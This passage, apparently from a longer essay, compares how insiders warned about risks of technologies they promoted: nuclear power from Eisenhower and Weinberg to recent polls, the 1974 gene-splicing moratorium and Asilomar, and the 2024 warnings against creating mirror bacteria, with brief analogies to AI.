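In *Atoms for Peace*, President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly that the newest atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that a single air group could carry more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in the Second World War. He said that if the two great powers simply went on threatening each other, the world would be accepting "the probability of civilization destroyed".

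He supported peaceful uses of atomic energy. He wanted governments to give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in places short of power. That material would then be unavailable for bombs. He admitted that the first contributions would be small, but said countries could start without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system.

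The United Nations unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and the agency began work the next year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. It later helped negotiate the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 31,000 by 1967, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Peaceful use of nuclear technology spread much as Eisenhower had hoped, but his plan did little to reduce the danger he had described.

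Almiron, Khozyainova and Freixes, in *Nuclear denial and the nuclear renaissance campaign*, regard the speech as the first step in a huge public relations effort to improve the atom's image after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Eisenhower was fairly open about this, saying he wanted to hasten the day when people would begin to lose their fear of the atom. His case was easier to make than that of most people who hold the combined position. He feared a catastrophe from weapons and expected the benefits to come from reactors, so he never had to say that a power station could cause a disaster.

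### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where he had spent much of his career developing reactors. In a 1971 lecture, printed in *Science* in 1972, he said that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use and could supply energy almost without limit or pollution if people handled them properly. In return, they asked for "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that no society was used to providing. Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, longer than any government has lasted.

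Weinberg thought the bargain worth making. He wanted a permanent body of specialists to watch over the reactors and the waste, much as a dedicated part of the armed forces guards nuclear weapons. Nobody can test in advance, as engineers can with a valve, whether people will still be guarding a waste store in 3,000 years. Weinberg still held his view in *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel, which restates the bargain in nearly the same terms.

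Weinberg's candour didn't help his career. In his memoirs, he recalled a powerful congressman, Chet Holifield, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg left Oak Ridge soon afterwards.

In his 1978 article *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg noted that voters in several American states had voted two to one against proposals to halt nuclear power. Other supporters of nuclear power took this as a mandate, but Weinberg thought that a main source of energy could not survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it. He had a point, because opponents may need to win only one of the many elections held during a reactor's decades of operation.

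### Media frames and two accidents

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how Americans talked about nuclear power in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They examined television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident, and sorted what they found into "packages", each built around a frame:

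- **Progress:** nuclear power is the next step in economic and technical development.
- **Energy independence:** it frees the country from foreign oil.
- **Soft paths:** society should choose conservation and small-scale renewable energy.
- **Public accountability:** the companies that run the plants answer to nobody.
- **Not cost-effective:** the plants are a bad investment.
- **Runaway:** people have released a force they can't control.
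- **Devil's bargain:** the benefits are real, but there will be a terrible price to pay.

The framing of nuclear power as progress had no serious competition until the late 1960s. Journalists mostly treated peaceful uses of nuclear energy as separate from the bomb, as Eisenhower had done. When part of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit in 1966, they gave the accident little coverage.

The devil's bargain is the closest of these frames to the combined position, but it is more fatalistic than Weinberg's version. He thought society could meet its side of the bargain indefinitely, whereas in the media's version the bargain ends in disaster. Speakers who concede a grave danger can't control who repeats the concession or why, and opponents of nuclear power could also use the idea of a devil's bargain. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on 34 years of American anti-nuclear rhetoric,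 lists "Devil's Bargain" among the opponents' four main packages.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* reports that public accountability and runaway technology became the main frames in the news, and that *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The contrast with 1966 suggests that an accident affects opinion more when people have already heard a frightening explanation for it. But Three Mile Island was also a much bigger accident, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

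In Louis Harris's national polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell by about ten percentage points within weeks, to a little under half. It recovered somewhat, then fell again in the early 1980s. By the time the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, opponents outnumbered supporters in most American polls. Chernobyl increased opposition further, to about 80% in Europe, according to slides by the psychologist Nick Pidgeon for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2011).

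After Three Mile Island, Weinberg wrote in *Nuclear Energy* that France and South Korea, which had little oil or coal, were building reactors quickly, while West Germans and Americans were growing more worried about contamination. France kept building after Chernobyl, but Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. The accidents can't have been the only cause of nuclear power's decline in the United States. Utilities there had almost stopped ordering reactors before 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

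Gamson and Modigliani thought journalists and the public influenced each other, and did not conclude that the media had changed people's minds. Their method could show which frames were common, but not how those frames affected readers. They also doubted that simply asking people whether they were for or against nuclear power could capture what they thought, because someone who saw it as a devil's bargain might answer either way.

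### Reluctant acceptance

British researchers later found a way to ask about mixed feelings. After 2000, British politicians began to present nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* (Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga, 2008) examined the public's response, using a survey of 1,491 people from October 2005. According to Ipsos' *Attitudes Towards Nuclear Energy And Climate Change*, many of those who accepted new nuclear power stations did so reluctantly, and only if the country also developed renewable energy. These people backed nuclear power as the lesser evil, a position the researchers called "reluctant acceptance".

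In a second survey, of 1,822 people in early 2010, support for nuclear power depended heavily on how the question was worded. Only about a third favoured it unconditionally, but a small majority favoured it if it would help to tackle climate change, and a similar share did if it would make energy supplies more secure. If the unconditional supporters also said yes to the conditional questions, roughly one person in five supported nuclear power only conditionally.

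*Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* reports that people who worried more about climate change were generally less likely to favour nuclear power. But when a question let people say they would accept nuclear power despite disliking it, those who worried more were more likely to accept it. A pollster who asked only whether people favoured nuclear power would have concluded that fear of climate change turns people against it. Polls on AI could mislead in the same way, because they rarely let people say that they dislike a technology but want it to continue.

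Pidgeon called this support "fragile", and he and his colleagues warned that a major accident anywhere in the world could change it dramatically. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, British support dipped but had largely recovered by the end of the year, so it was less fragile than they feared. In Germany the government decided within months to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023.

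Public distrust of nuclear power has persisted alongside acceptance of it. Pidgeon told a workshop in the United States that British surveys consistently find that the public distrusts nuclear power and favours strong regulation (National Academies, *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power*, 2022). In the United States, Gallup found in March 2025 that 61% of adults favoured nuclear energy, up from 44% in 2016. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 59% wanted more nuclear power plants, up from 43% in 2020. Ainsworth (2026), in a Canadian dissertation, describes nuclear energy's shift from a symbol of catastrophe to a "necessary reward" in the effort to cut carbon emissions.

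Although national majorities support nuclear power, the National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) ranks public opposition among the main obstacles to new American plants. A person can support nuclear power in a national poll and still fight a reactor ten miles from home. Neither Gallup nor Pew offered an option for reluctant support, so their figures don't show how many of the new supporters have stopped being afraid.

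### The moratorium on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, means cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. By 1974 biologists had put frog genes into *E. coli*, which copied them as it multiplied. This bacterium also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A scientist might therefore carry a dangerous gene out of the laboratory in gut bacteria, and the gene might spread.

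In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

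The letter's signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a delay might prevent some worthwhile experiments. They wanted the delay to last until researchers had assessed the dangers better or found ways to contain them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone complied, though many scientists protested. The nearest precedent in Time's *DOOMSDAY* is from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Those physicists continued their research.

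The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with around 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out the experiments that worried them most, including copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

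In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH funding, so a private company could legally ignore them.

That summer, Harvard University's plan for a laboratory at the second-highest level alarmed Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. After crowded public hearings, the city council imposed its own temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including an engineer, a doctor and a nurse, to examine them. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the council agreed. The residents had no careers at stake, so the fact that they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists is better evidence for it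 than another meeting of biologists would have been. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. By then researchers had tested some of the fears directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Congress considered several bills to regulate gene splicing but passed none. James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the letter, came to regret it as an overreaction.

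Americans seem to have ended up with mixed views of genetic engineering. In a survey for the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, published in 1987, about two-thirds thought it would make life better. Just over half thought its products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger to people or the environment, so at least a sixth of the public must have believed both.

### Who decided what Asilomar was about

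The organisers at Asilomar confined the discussion largely to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and altering human genes, subjects on which molecular biologists had no special authority and which might have divided the meeting. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. He said they were "making public policy" in private.

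Historians and sociologists such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge board, developed the criticism that by treating gene splicing as a question of containment, the scientists made it one that only they could answer. Once they had answered it, the case for outside control looked weak. On this view, the moratorium protected the field from legislation at least as much as it protected the public.

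Paul Berg, who led the group behind the letter, defended the narrow agenda in a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He argued that the meeting had little time and that its openness had won public trust. He also doubted that a similar meeting would work for later disputes, since most of the scientists of 1975 worked in public institutions and many of their successors had ties to companies. Both sides may be right. A broader meeting might well have failed to agree on safety rules within a few days, but scientists had to return to one of the questions left out in 1975, the altering of human genes, when new editing tools appeared four decades later.

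### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Biologists might one day assemble one, though it could not evolve from ordinary life.

The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, early enthusiasts for mirror life, promoted it in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

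Church was also one of the 38 scientists behind a warning in *Science* in December 2024. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria would be dangerous because of the same isolation that had made them seem safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely react to mirror-image molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria could still grow, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and are plentiful in soil, water and living bodies. In the worst case, they would spread like an invasive species and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

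Adamala and colleagues considered and rejected the safeguards that had satisfied the scientists at Asilomar. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error could undo that dependence, and someone else could deliberately build a version without it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people or crops but could never reach every forest and ocean.

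The scientists who warned about mirror life also saw little to gain from creating it. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting medicines because the body has trouble breaking them down, but chemists can make them without a mirror organism. When the benefit is this small, the formula for tolerable risk gives a very low limit. If success is worth 100 and doing without mirror bacteria is worth 99.9, people should accept no more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

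The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms and that funders refuse to support attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, and they wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. Because they opposed creating the organisms, their position on mirror life itself is closer to differential technology development than to the combined position, with a safer substitute supplying most of the benefits.

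Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were now warning against. Most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Both facts make the warning more credible, for the same reason that the criminal in the persuasion experiment was convincing when he argued for tougher law enforcement.

Governments and scientific bodies responded quickly to the warnings about mirror life, though the technology may be 10 to 30 years away. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) list many of the responses in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester later that year. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February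 2026, a Chinese arms-control association and an American security group jointly called for international frameworks against mirror life. The following month, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, recommending international guardrails well before anyone could build such an organism.

The United States Government (2026) went further on 20 July by prohibiting federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition appears in a footnote to a much broader policy against research that makes microbes more dangerous. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, and the government acknowledged that stopping them would take new legislation. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government had banned mirror life by law as of September.

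The broader policy also shows how restraint can extend to related research. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025 on suspicion of dangerous research, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even some scientists who want stricter oversight told reporters that the wording was too vague to apply.

Not everyone accepts a ban on mirror life. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, want the debate to cover biosafety but also opportunities, such as more stable medicines and long-term storage of information. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where a society of researchers who build artificial cells discussed how to regulate the work. But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone"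 agreed creating mirror life was a very bad idea.

The public has had little part in these warnings. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) gives advice on how to explain the danger, which suggests that researchers expect most people to be new to the subject.

### Cost, testing and accidents

The three cases differ in ways that could explain why restraint was easier in some than in others.

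| | Nuclear power | Gene splicing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| What restraint would cost | A large source of electricity | Some experiments, many of them only postponed | A research goal with few unique benefits |
| Who would pay most | Electricity users, power companies and their workers | The scientists who proposed it and their colleagues | A few scientists, including some signatories |
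| Could researchers test the danger safely? | In part | Largely | Only indirectly |
| Serious accident? | Yes | None known | Not yet possible |

Scientists could impose the 1974 moratorium because they bore most of the burden themselves and it lasted months. Berg himself had planned an experiment of the kind he asked others to postpone. Nobody could have halted nuclear power with so little harm to others, because millions of people used the electricity and the alternative was often coal, which kills people through air pollution. The AI companies' proposals for pacing are more like a halt to nuclear power than the gene-splicing moratorium, because patients and investors would share the burden.

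Biologists could also test the risks of gene splicing by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and relax the rules when the mice stayed healthy. With mirror life, researchers can study how the immune system reacts to single mirror molecules, but a complete test would require creating the organism they want to prevent. According to notes from the British expert meeting, "we won't understand many risks" of mirror life unless someone creates it. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a partial solution for detection. They want to identify mirror bacteria by the light that fluorescent dyes give off when attached to them, and to test the method on a left-handed form of DNA that occurs in ordinary cells.

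A long period without accidents can reassure people more than it should. If a million similar experiments have caused no disaster, the chance that another like them will is very probably below about three in a million. But that record is little guide to the risk of a new kind of experiment, just as safe doses of one vaccine are little guide to the safety of a new one. The lack of accidents also can't show whether gene splicing was always harmless or whether the precautions of the 1970s helped.

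These differences suggest explanations but can't confirm them. Three factors, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and three cases cover at most three of those. With gene splicing, restraint required little sacrifice, the danger could be tested and no accident occurred, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the dispute fade. The cases also differed in other ways. Nuclear power was associated with the bomb from the start, and the oil crisis of 1973 made energy a national concern just after Weinberg's lecture was published.

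These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. Suppose insiders gave warnings in 40 fields, and work continued in 20 and stopped in 20. People would remember mostly the fields where work continued, because those technologies became part of ordinary life, and might conclude that warnings never stop work. A fairer study would first collect warnings from old journals and conference records, then look up what happened to each field. It would also need to include fields where insiders saw a danger and said nothing, which would be much harder to find.
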